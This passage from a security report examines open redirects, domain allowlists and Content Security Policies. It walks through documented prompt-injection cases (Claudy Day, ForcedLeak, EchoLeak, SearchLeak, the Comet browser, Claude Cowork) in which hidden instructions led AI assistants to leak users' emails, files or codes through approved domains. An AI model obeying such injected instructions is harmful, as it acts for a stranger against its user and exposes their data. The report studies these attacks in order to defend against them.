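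Many redirects have a fixed destination that an outsider can't change. Others read the destination from the link, so one small program can handle every outgoing link on the site. This is safe if the program checks the destination before forwarding anyone, which an open redirect doesn't do.

### Where to check

Suppose a company has approved two domains for its agent, supplier.example and catalogue.example. A click-tracking firm owns tracker.example, and an attacker owns stranger.example. The company's software could check only the domain in the link, only the domain where the agent ends up, or every domain along the way.

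| Route | First domain only | Final domain only | Every hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier → stranger | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| supplier → tracker → catalogue | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| supplier → catalogue, at an address the attacker chose | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Checking the final domain catches a plain open redirect, but perhaps too late. If the agent follows the redirects to find out where they end, it has already contacted stranger.example, and the URL it requested may have carried data. Software that checks each hop before making the request avoids this, but it also blocks ordinary click tracking unless the company adds tracker.example to the allowlist. Adding it exposes the company to any open redirect at the tracking firm.

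Checking domains does not stop the route in the last row, because the company has approved both domains. The attacker chooses only the rest of the address, which can determine what the second site does when the agent or user arrives. The claude.com case of 2026 followed this kind of route.

### From a million links to 79%

In December 2008, a search by the blog CyberCrime & Doing Time found more than a million links that all led to one rogue domain, according to The Register's *Scareware mongers hitch free ride on Microsoft.com and others* (2008). The links appeared to point to Microsoft, US government and media sites. People who clicked on them reached a page that offered a video or told them to install harmful software presented as security software. The figure is a count of links, so it gives little indication of how many sites had the flaw or how many people were deceived.

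Shue and colleagues measured how common the flaw was. They collected about 2.5 million pages from popular sites, a web directory and sites that people in their university department had looked up during one week, and found 557,646 working redirects. In 161,142 of these, the link openly named the destination and the group could test replacing it with a page of their own. The server forwarded them to their page in 128,058 cases, or 79%. Another 2,346 redirects had some protection, but simple changes to the link defeated it.

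The 79% applies only to the type of redirect that is easiest to abuse. Of all the redirects the group confirmed, 23% were open. The group counted links rather than sites, so one large site with a faulty redirect could account for thousands. However, they could test only redirects recognisable from the link, and they regard their total as a lower bound. Popular sites had the highest proportion of open redirects, which is a problem for anyone who approves domains by reputation. The figures are too old to show how common the flaw is today.

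### Snapchat and American Express, 2022

INKY followed two phishing campaigns that used open redirects between mid-May and late July 2022. In one, it detected 6,812 emails over two and a half months with links that passed through Snapchat. These emails came from hijacked accounts and posed as messages from DocuSign, FedEx or Microsoft. In the other, it detected 2,029 emails in two days with links that passed through American Express. The links in both campaigns led to imitation Microsoft pages that collected passwords.

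American Express fixed its redirect soon after the campaign began, and the links then led to a real American Express error page. The volunteer project Open Bug Bounty had reported Snapchat's flaw to the company on 4 August 2021, but it was still there when INKY wrote about it a year later.

INKY counted only the emails that its own product detected, so the true totals were probably higher. INKY doesn't say how many people entered a password. The comparison between the companies is still useful because American Express showed that a large firm could fix such a flaw quickly once it chose to.

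### When the security company supplies the redirect

Some email security companies rewrite the links in their customers' mail, a practice called link wrapping. The new link leads to the company's server, which checks the original destination when somebody clicks, and then either blocks it or forwards the reader. Checking at that point is useful because a page may turn malicious, or investigators may discover that it is malicious, after the email has arrived.

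Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* (2025) describes how attackers used this protection to disguise malicious links in June and July 2025. The attackers took over mailboxes at organisations whose mail Proofpoint or Intermedia protected. When they sent a malicious link through one of these mailboxes, the security company wrapped it in a link that began with its own domain, which the attackers could then send to other people. Some links also passed through a link shortener or a page at the marketing company Constant Contact before reaching a fake Microsoft login page.

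A wrapping service differs slightly from an open redirect because the attackers apparently needed a protected mailbox to get a link wrapped. Nobody had broken into Intermedia, and its service had made each link in the normal way. But the service's domain showed only that a link had passed through a scanner, not that the scanner had found the destination safe. The scanner forwarded readers to any phishing page it did not yet recognise.

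Cloudflare sells email security too, so it had a reason to publicise its competitors' trouble. It shows several of the emails but doesn't say how many it saw. The large sums it quotes for fraud and identity theft are general US figures, not losses from this campaign. But Cloudflare is right that a filter that judges links by the reputation of their domain will pass these links, because the domain belongs to a security company. An agent with that domain on its allowlist would make the same mistake. Wrapping still has an advantage over an ordinary redirect, because the security company can later disable a bad link for everyone who received it.

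### Why site owners left them open

Even the people who catalogue software flaws paid little attention to open redirects at first. In 2008 Steven Christey of MITRE, which maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, told the blogger behind HolisticInfoSec (2008) that the list's entry on open redirects was sparse and dated, and that there were no defining papers to cite. The blogger wrote one, and the study by Shue and colleagues came out at about the same time.

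Better documentation did not change site owners' incentives. INKY suggests that they neglect open redirects because an attacker can't use them to damage the site or steal its data. The owner risks some embarrassment, while the victims may lose passwords and money. This mismatch was especially bad in the Snapchat campaign, where people lost their Microsoft passwords but only Snapchat could close the redirect.

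Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws could have corrected for this, but Google's *Open redirectors* says the company won't file a bug for an open redirect alone. Critics say that people hover over a link, see a trusted name and then don't check the address bar after clicking. Google replies that the address shown on hovering is unreliable because attackers can falsify it in other ways, and that a few well-monitored redirects bring clear benefits and pose "very little practical risk". mz defended the policy on the Full Disclosure mailing list as merely a decision not to pay $500 for such reports.

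Google does accept reports of open redirects that help an attacker do something worse than phishing. This can happen in login systems, because the address that returns a visitor to a site may contain a code proving that they have signed in. In September 2026 the makers of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, fixed a flaw in how their MCP package handled login redirects. Barnes (2026) warned in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that some security scanners might miss the flaw because it had no number yet in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

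Google's argument about hovering is reasonable for people. It is also a good argument against allowlists that check only the start of a link, since they rely on the sign that Google calls unreliable. The claim about monitoring looks weaker after autumn 2025. Patrick (2025), in *apis.google.com*, reported on 16 October that attackers had been using a redirect on a Google domain for phishing since at least 15 September. On 8 November, more than three weeks after this public warning, Segura (2025), in *CWE-601 in malvertising campaign (11-8-2025)*, found the same redirect behind an ad in Google's search results. The ad appeared in a search for the Arc browser and displayed Google Drive's address, but it sent people to a site outside Google.

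In April 2026 a forum user, dragoangel (2026), reported that one of Google's link-sharing services could answer an automated check differently from a real visit, so a malicious link might get past a scanner. Google kept its policy and declined to track this as a security bug because it mainly helped phishing. An agent that checks a link in one step and opens it in another could be fooled in the same way.

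### The redirect on claude.com

On 18 March 2026, Elad Luz of Oasis Security, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, described an open redirect on claude.com, an Anthropic domain. The redirect forwarded visitors to any address named in the link, on any domain. In *Claudy Day*, Luz (2026) combined it with two other flaws in Anthropic's products.

An attacker still had to get people to click. Luz's idea was to buy an ad. By his account, Google's ad rules required the address displayed in an ad to match the hostname of the link behind it, to prevent misleading ads. The redirect link's hostname was claude.com, so an ad could display that address, as a genuine one would, and then take people to a different site. An advertiser could also choose who saw the ad, by profession or even from a list of email addresses.

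In Luz's full attack, the ad led through claude.com to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The chat opened with a harmless request already in the text box, along with hidden instructions to upload earlier conversations to the attacker's account. If the user pressed Enter, Claude received both.

Google's defence of open redirects assumes that a careful person can recognise the wrong site on arrival, but checking the address bar would not have helped here because the user really was on Anthropic's site. An allowlist containing both domains would have approved every hop. But a stranger had written part of a message that Claude took to be the user's, and so gained the user's authority.

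The evidence is weaker for the advertising step than for the redirect. The technical report *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (2026) includes previews of Google Search and Gmail ads that show claude.com beside a link to a third-party site, but a preview doesn't prove that Google would have let the ad run. Google's *Destination requirements* forbid redirects from an ad's landing address to another domain, so Luz's ad would have broken the written rules even if it passed the hostname check. In 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*, which covers a different malicious ad, Google said that AI tools and human reviewers catch the vast majority of such ads before anyone sees them.

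Some do get through, however. The ad that Segura found four months earlier was live, and it used a redirect to display a trusted domain, much as Luz describes. It is therefore quite likely that an ad for the claude.com redirect could have run, at least for a while. CPO Magazine's *Claude “Claudy Day” Attack Chain Leverages Vulnerability in Search Results* reports that the researchers did not mention anyone using the attack against real people.

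When Luz published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden instructions but was still working on the redirect and the upload. Oasis's page still gave the same status when it was updated on 27 May 2026. There seems to be no later public statement about whether Anthropic has closed the redirect. Fixing the hidden instructions first made sense because it broke the attack on Claude's users. But until Anthropic also closed the redirect, attackers could still use a claude.com link to send people to an ordinary phishing page.

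Google has since relaxed its advertising rule. From early July 2026, an ad may redirect to another domain in certain circumstances with Google's prior approval, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Google's example is a manufacturer that sends shoppers to an approved list of retailers. If Google checks the actual destinations against that list, this is safer than checking only the hostname. It would no longer be safer if the manufacturer could later change the destinations without another review.

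### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to link directly to the destination, which means giving up click tracking. A site that keeps its redirect can forward visitors only to destinations on an approved list. This is easy for a company that links to a dozen partners, but Shue and colleagues point out that the list can become long and that somebody has to maintain it. A search engine or webmail service could hardly list every site its users might want to visit.

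They propose a way to do without the list. The site keeps a secret value and adds a token to each redirect link that it creates:

token = H(secret, destination)

H is a hash function, as in the signed photographs. When somebody follows the link, the server recomputes the token and refuses to forward them if it doesn't match. An outsider who changes the destination can't compute the new token without the secret. The calculation takes little computing power and visitors don't notice it, so this is probably the best choice for many sites. But the token proves only that the site made the link. If the site automatically makes links for any URL its users submit, a stranger can get a valid token for a malicious page, much as the attackers got wrapped links from Proofpoint. Some sites also make their tokens expire, which limits abuse but breaks links that people have saved.

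Another proposal in the same study is for the server to check which page the visitor came from, as reported by the browser, and redirect only those who came from its own pages. This would also block people who clicked a genuine link in an email, and some browsers and security programs don't send the information. mz called this kind of check "largely useless in real-world apps".

Many sites show a warning before redirecting visitors, which gives attentive readers a chance to notice the new domain. But Shue and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings they see constantly. An agent may do no better, because to it the warning is just another page with a button to press. The warning protects an agent only if the surrounding software treats it as a reason to stop.

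Agent makers can't repair other people's websites, so they have to check addresses themselves, and even simple checks can fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a list of trusted domains that it could contact without asking the user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6486 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* explains that the software compared only part of the address with the list, so an attacker could register a domain that passed. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111. OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) classifies the flaw as an open redirect and rates its severity as high. The rating is understandable because the agent could send data to the wrong domain without anyone clicking anything.

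Checking every hop stops more attacks but interferes with ordinary browsing. *Shady Paths*, a study of detecting malicious redirect chains, notes that advertising networks use redirects extensively to choose an ad for each visitor, and that the main difficulty is telling harmful chains from legitimate ones. A strict agent would stop at many harmless trackers and login services. If it asked the manager each time, the manager would soon approve the requests without reading them. If the company added all these sites to the list, it would have to trust the redirects on all of them.

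Testing a link in advance also has a drawback. Following it shows the server's operator that somebody has received it, and a phisher can use that to confirm that an email address works. Shue and colleagues suggest that a browser replace the destination with a harmless test page and see whether the site forwards it there. This would reveal an open redirect without contacting the phisher, but it would slow browsing, so they would limit it to links that arrive from other sites or by email.

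None of these checks would reliably have stopped the redirect from claude.com to claude.ai, since a site may have good reason to forward visitors to its owner's other domain. OpenAI handles redirects by approving exact addresses instead of whole domains. Luz recommends that a site accepting a prepared prompt from a link remove anything the user can't see, and that the agent ask before it uses a tool on the first message. People who open prepared prompts from colleagues would then have to give an extra confirmation whenever the prompt needed a tool.

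## Approved image domains in business assistants: ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Luz's attack needed an upload tool to get conversations out of Claude, but some assistants can leak data just by displaying an image. When an answer contains an image, the browser usually requests it without a click, which sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. Suppose the purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarise the supplier's email, which contains a prompt injection. The injection could make the assistant add an image to its summary, with the manager's highest acceptable price written into the image's address. Whoever runs the image server would find the price in its log, while the manager might see only a broken image.

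Makers of assistants guard against this with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. One rule lists the domains from which the browser may load images. If an image is on any other domain, the browser doesn't request it and no data leaves. The browser applies the rule whatever the model writes, so even a successful injection can't switch it off.

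Site owners use the image rule to list the sources from which their pages can load images, but in an assistant the list also limits where image requests can send data. In 2025 and 2026, security companies described three ways around such lists, one in Salesforce's Agentforce and two in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Web researchers had already known for years that lists of approved domains were hard to keep safe.

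### What Google found in 26,011 policies

CSP was mainly meant to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into somebody else's page. The browser treats the script as the site's own, so it can act with the visitor's login. A site with a CSP can list the domains it allows scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found CSP policies on roughly 1.7 million hostnames. Many of these were online shops that ran on the same few systems and had identical policies, so the group counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. Using software to check them, they found that 94.72% would not stop an attacker who could already insert material into a page from running a script.

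This figure is weaker evidence against allowlists than it looks, because most site owners had disabled the protection themselves. Among the policies meant to stop injected scripts, 87.63% allowed any script written directly into the page, so it hardly mattered which domains they listed. Site owners probably allowed these scripts because removing them from an old site means rewriting much of it.

But many of the lists were unsafe too. In 75.81% of all policies, the site owner had approved at least one host that an attacker could use to run a script. The 2,437 strict policies, whose owners had avoided the obvious mistakes, are probably the fairest test, and 41.65% of them included an unsafe host. The group considers these figures lower bounds because its software looked for only a few known problems.

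The unsafe hosts were unsafe because of what they normally served, not because anyone had broken into them. Some ran a data service that returns its answer as a script and lets the requester choose part of that script. Others stored a copy of AngularJS, a programming library that treats some of the text on a page as code. Neither practice endangers the host, so its owner has little reason to stop, just as site owners had little reason to close open redirects. Of the 15 hosts that sites approved most often, 14 had such a problem, although for two of them it mattered only if the site had another lax setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, whose employees wrote the study. Approving only large, competent companies would therefore not have solved the problem.

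Longer lists were less safe. Very short lists were still fairly safe, but the group could bypass 94.8% of policies that approved 12 hosts, the median number. One unsafe host is enough to make the whole list bypassable, much as one careless certificate authority can endanger every website.

A site owner can narrow an allowlist entry from a whole host to a single directory. However, for privacy reasons, browsers stop checking the directory after a redirect. An open redirect on one approved host can therefore lead to any page on another approved host, including pages the owner meant to exclude.

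### Approving scripts instead of hosts

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could keep a long list of script hosts safe in practice, and proposed approving individual scripts instead. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a nonce, which is a random, single-use value. It puts the nonce in the policy and on every approved script, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker can't guess the nonce, so the browser blocks an inserted script even if it comes from a host that the site uses every day.

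Scripts often load other scripts, which would not have the nonce. The group therefore proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which also approves any script that an approved script loads. This is transitive trust, but the site owner chooses it knowingly. The group acknowledges that if an attacker can influence the address from which an approved script loads another, the browser will run whatever script is there, whereas a list of hosts would have limited the possible addresses.

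Google had tried both methods on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. It introduced a list of approved hosts in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to the list that year to keep up with the application and its libraries. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included an unsafe service. Google then replaced it with nonces and "strict-dynamic", and had not needed to change the policy again when the study came out. The switch was easy partly because the application's scripts already had nonces, an advantage most sites lacked.

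The study didn't measure image allowlists, so its percentages don't apply to assistants. The group considered image rules a minor defence because an attacker who can run scripts can bypass them. Image rules matter more in an assistant, where an injection that can't run a script may still add an image.

Nonces would not be a simple remedy there either. They work because a site knows which scripts it wrote, but an assistant's maker doesn't know in advance which images the model will put in an answer. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's approval of exact addresses.

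### Approved domains that nobody owned

*Complex Security Policy?*, a later study by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used the Internet Archive's copies of 10,000 popular sites to track how their policies changed from 2012 to 2018. Few sites had adopted the Google group's proposal. Of the 478 that restricted scripts at some point in 2018, only 24 used nonces and 8 used "strict-dynamic". At the end of the period, almost 90% of the policies that restricted scripts still allowed any script written into the page. One likely reason is that many pages attach small pieces of code to buttons and other elements, and nonces can't approve these.

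Lists of hosts took a lot of upkeep. Airbnb began testing a policy in November 2014 and several times fell back on approving every site with an encrypted connection. It didn't settle on a list of 33 sites until March 2018. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, gave up after 29 attempts at a working policy.

Roth and colleagues also checked who controlled the approved domains. Of the 373 sites that had approved domains for scripts, 50 (13%) had at some time trusted a domain that an attacker could have exploited. In 15 cases the domain had expired or nobody had ever registered it, so anyone could have bought it. The restaurant site Zomato, for example, trusted an expired domain for 39 days. Eleven sites appeared to have mistyped a name, and 26 had approved a domain that pointed to a private network address, which an attacker on the visitor's own network could have used. The group had registration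 records only from 2016, so it probably missed some earlier lapses.

A domain's owner may let it expire without telling the sites that have approved it. A policy can therefore become unsafe without anyone editing it, while the site works exactly as before. This later happened to Salesforce.

### ForcedLeak: a domain for five dollars

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents that work with those records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a public form where potential customers, or "leads", submit their details. Anyone can fill in the form, and the text goes straight into the company's database.

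Researchers at the security company Noma put a prompt injection in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead, the agent followed the injected instructions as well as the employee's. It collected the email addresses of other leads and added an image to its answer, with the addresses included in the image request.

Salesforce's CSP should have stopped the browser from loading the image. Willison points out in *ForcedLeak* that the policy was in place, but one domain on its allowlist had expired. According to The Hacker News (2025), the domain was related to Salesforce and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. A buyer could also have obtained a genuine certificate for it, and the domain would then have passed every technical check. An allowlist of names doesn't record who can own each domain, which was the only thing that had changed.

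According to Paganini's *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (2025), Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce put its main fix in place on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes only what Noma demonstrated and what an attacker could have done, although its headline suggests a real theft.

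Salesforce took back the domain, which closed this route. It also began to enforce a second allowlist, called Trusted URLs, within the services that run its agents. The company told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that the patches prevent agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. This is broader than a CSP, which applies only to what a browser loads, because an agent can also contact an address directly from Salesforce's servers. Salesforce described the control as an extra defence for when a prompt injection has already succeeded.

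Salesforce therefore responded to a neglected allowlist by enforcing another, which also needs upkeep. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that customers' administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption. An administrator in a hurry has good reason to approve too many. Noma's report, which Salesforce Ben quotes, presents the new enforcement as a way to ensure that trusted domains "are appropriately maintained". Enforcement alone can't do this, because somebody still has to notice when a domain lapses. The browser was already enforcing the old list when it let the image through.

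Salesforce's current instructions also show how a list of sources an assistant may read can become a list of places it may send data. Agentforce Coworker, an assistant in beta testing, removes web addresses from its answers by default. In *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, Salesforce tells administrators to add their outside data sources as trusted addresses, and gives the whole Google Docs domain as an example. A company would do this to bring its own files into the assistant, but the entry covers documents by anyone with a Google account. The entry alone doesn't show whether a stranger could collect data sent to that domain, so the administrator would have to check that separately.

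### EchoLeak: Microsoft's own service fetched the address

Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that his group had disclosed three months earlier. Both attacks used an injection and an image, but in EchoLeak the approved domain had not expired and Microsoft still controlled it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails and files. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. An outsider could send the employee an email containing a prompt injection. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search turned up that email, Copilot could follow the instructions in it and put confidential material into the address of an image. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee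 didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had several defences. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes one program that tried to detect injections in incoming text and another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Aim Labs found wording and formatting that got past both. The last defence, the CSP, stopped the browser from loading images directly from an unknown server.

However, the list of approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a web address on request to prepare a preview. The browser contacted only this service. The service, a confused deputy like Copilot itself, then fetched the attacker's address from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's policy didn't apply, and the request carried the confidential material.

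After an open redirect, the browser makes the second request itself, so it can check the new domain against the list. Here, the server at the approved domain makes the second request, so even software that checked every hop the browser made would have allowed this route.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring and finished in May, working on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a critical score of 9.3. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in use. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data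 exfiltration*.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from a company's own documents more strictly, and mention reports that Microsoft had introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. Excluding outside messages would keep a stranger's instructions from reaching Copilot, but it would also prevent Copilot from summarising a supplier's email, which a purchasing manager would want it to do.

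### SearchLeak: the same gap a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis described another attack on the business version of Copilot. It began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which anti-phishing software would probably have allowed. Clicking the link opened Copilot's search page with a request already written, and Copilot carried it out without waiting for the user to confirm. As in Luz's attack on Claude, the assistant treated a stranger's text as the user's own request.

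Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the data then left. Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. A Microsoft safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had begun to display it. The CSP allowed images from Bing, which had a service that fetched pictures from outside addresses to analyse them. Bing therefore passed the data on to an outside address, as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

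Leaking even an email's subject line could be dangerous, because it may contain a security code that is valid for a few minutes. Copilot could also reach the user's calendar and any company files the user was allowed to open.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, rates the flaw critical and states that the company has fully mitigated it and customers don't need to act. It lists no known exploitation. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, since Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than anyone to look for misuse, but it isn't proof, because requests from Copilot to Bing could easily look normal.

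The Hacker News notes that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score accounts for the victim having to click a link. The same formula gives 7.5 if no click is needed, which may explain the difference. Neither score measures how much a particular company would lose, which depends on what its employees' accounts can access.

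There seems to be no public account of whether Microsoft reviewed its other approved domains after EchoLeak. If it did, the review missed Bing. That would be an understandable mistake, because the entry covered every address under bing.com, and a search engine has many services. A reviewer could confirm that Microsoft owned the domain without knowing that one of those services would fetch a URL supplied by a stranger. Varonis advises companies to check their lists for approved domains that fetch URLs in this way. Microsoft's customers could not have changed Copilot's list, but The Hacker News points out that they can limit the damage from a future leak by letting Copilot index less.

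### What an allowlist did stop

Allowlists did better in an experiment reported in *Silent Egress* (2026) by Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay. The researchers built an agent that automatically previews web pages and gave it a made-up secret to protect. The user always asked it to summarise a page, which contained an injected instruction to send the secret to an outside server.

The group varied which of four parts of the page held the injection, whether the page was reached directly or through redirects, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in pieces. It ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88.1%. The rate was about 99% when the agent had to send the secret whole and about 77% when it had to split it. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's written answer looked harmless, so checking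 only the answer would have missed the leak. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

The group then tested defences separately, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels around outside text | 100% | 100% |
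| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Check for redirects and suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist blocked every request, although the agent tried to send the secret in every run. A warning works only if the model follows it, and the model may follow the injection instead. The allowlist check runs after the model has decided, so the model's reasons don't affect it.

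A correctly written check was almost certain to get a perfect score, because the list had only four domains, the software required an exact match, and the group deliberately chose an attacker's domain that wasn't on the list. The experiment therefore confirms that an allowlist blocks unlisted domains, but it doesn't test attacks like ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, in which the data went through approved domains.

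Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can send data through compromised legitimate sites, lapsed subdomains or open redirects on trusted sites. They made the test easy for the attacker by putting the secret directly in the model's prompt and giving the agent few instructions of its own. They tested only Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, and suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The 88% rate is probably not typical, since Khodayari and colleagues saw far lower compliance with the injections they found on the open web.

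The results for the two filters in the last rows are also puzzling. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. The group suggests that the model avoids random-looking text when it is monitored, but describes no way for the model to know about the filter. A difference in the set-up or the counting seems more likely. This doesn't undermine the allowlist result, which follows from how the check works, but it is a reason not to rank the defences by this table.

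The attacks on Copilot also offer some evidence in favor of allowlists. In both cases the CSP blocked the simplest route, an image on the attacker's own server, so the researchers had to find an approved service that would fetch outside addresses. Varonis states that SearchLeak would have failed without that service. An allowlist makes an attack harder even when it doesn't prevent it, and it has little downside if the list is short and somebody maintains it.

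It doesn't restore the user's control of the agent, however. In the eBay experiment, the agent was still following the stranger's instructions when the software blocked its request. Such an agent could change a record or write a false summary without contacting any outside domain. Lan and colleagues propose software that marks outside text and tracks its influence on the agent's actions, so that it can stop a request prompted by a stranger's page even if the destination is approved. They have not built it, and it would be difficult to apply strictly, because the manager's reply to the supplier is supposed to depend on what the supplier wrote.

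## Trusted sites that carry strangers' text

The company may have allowlisted the supplier's domain because the purchasing manager trusts the supplier, but customers wrote the reviews on the site. On some other sites, users write almost everything. GitHub holds code and discussions by millions of programmers, Google Docs holds documents by anyone with an account, and volunteers can change most Wikipedia articles without asking first. A company that approves one of these domains approves everyone who writes there, including people who join later.

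The author can also change after approval. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed this for training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image collections often consisted of links, and some of the linked domains had expired, so anyone who bought them could replace the images. The group estimated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known collections. Wikipedia's text changes constantly even though its domain doesn't change hands, and many developers train on periodic snapshots of it. If Wikipedia takes a snapshot while a false edit is live, the edit stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site.

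Publishing a hash with each link would let a downloader detect a replaced image, though it would also flag harmless changes such as resizing. An agent that opens an article gets whichever version is live at that moment and has no such reference to check it against.

### A comment on Reddit

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can act for the user. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described how a stranger's text could take control of Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

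In the demonstration, the stranger's text was a comment on Reddit. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* reports that Comet retrieved a one-time password from the user's Gmail account and posted it in Reddit's comment box, where the attacker could read it.

Every site involved was genuine, and the user had accounts on them. An allowlist containing Reddit and Gmail would have permitted each step. The browser's usual separation of sites didn't help, because Comet's agent opened Gmail as the logged-in user. Chrome later introduced limits on which sites an agent may use for a given task. The instructions came from Reddit, and the results were sent back there. Strangers who can post comments on a site can usually read comments there too, so letting an agent both read and write on that site gives them a way to send it instructions and collect the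 results.

According to ToolsLib's *AI Security*, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity introduced an incomplete fix two days later. A patch seemed to work on 13 August, but Brave found after publishing on 20 August that the problem remained. Brave advised browser makers to ask the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and to keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

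Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was developing a rival agent called Leo. This may explain why they examined Comet first, but there is little reason to doubt that the flaw was real, since Perplexity tried to fix it. In a later report, which Willison also quotes, Brave described indirect prompt injection as a "systemic challenge" for all AI-powered browsers.

### Other customers of an approved service

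Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, works on files in folders the user selects. It runs code in a sandbox that blocks most outgoing connections, but the sandbox could reach Anthropic's API. Within days of the release, PromptArmor, a company that sells security services for AI products, demonstrated that a prompt injection in a document could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account through that API. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed.

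The files went to a real Anthropic server over an encrypted connection. The assumption that data sent to Anthropic would stay in the user's own account was wrong, because Anthropic's service normally stores an upload in the account whose key comes with it. To prevent this, the sandbox would have had to check whose account was receiving the files, since even a stricter domain check would have let them through.

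Many commonly approved domains have this weakness. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) reviews several that companies approve for coding agents:

- **npm:** agents need it to install packages, but anyone with a free account can publish a package, so a hijacked agent could publish company data in one.
- **GitHub:** agents fetch code from it, but strangers can also post instructions there or receive data in a public repository.
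- **Google Docs:** a company may want its agent to read its own documents, but the same domain hosts forms that send their answers to whoever created them.
- **Cloud providers:** a company may need only its own storage, but an entry for all of a provider's subdomains also covers servers that an attacker rents there.

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in making allowlists look dangerous, and it doesn't say how often attackers use these routes. But its reasoning depends only on how the services ordinarily work, which anyone can check. It advises companies to approve the exact address of their own storage and block everything the agent doesn't need. This works for cloud storage, where each customer usually has a separate address, but not where all customers share one address and differ only in their login details, as in the Cowork case.

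### What strangers have left on real sites

The survey by Khodayari and colleagues gives some idea of how often strangers plant instructions on other people's sites. Site operators were responsible for about four in five injections, but strangers account for a larger share when affected sites are counted instead. Of the 285 hosts in the public archive with a confirmed injection, 179 had one from the operator, 25 had one in material such as job advertisements, and 81 had one in user comments. The domain's owner was therefore not responsible for the injection on 37% of the affected hosts.

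Data from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Few were as dangerous as the one in the Comet demonstration. Only 13, on ten hosts, were attempts to obtain confidential data. More than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 1,521 were promotional, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Thousands of others were instructions to produce nonsense.

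These figures probably understate the danger to an agent with a mailbox. Such agents do much of their work behind a login, and the archive has little material from there. A site can also show an injection to just the agents it targets, so the archive may miss it.

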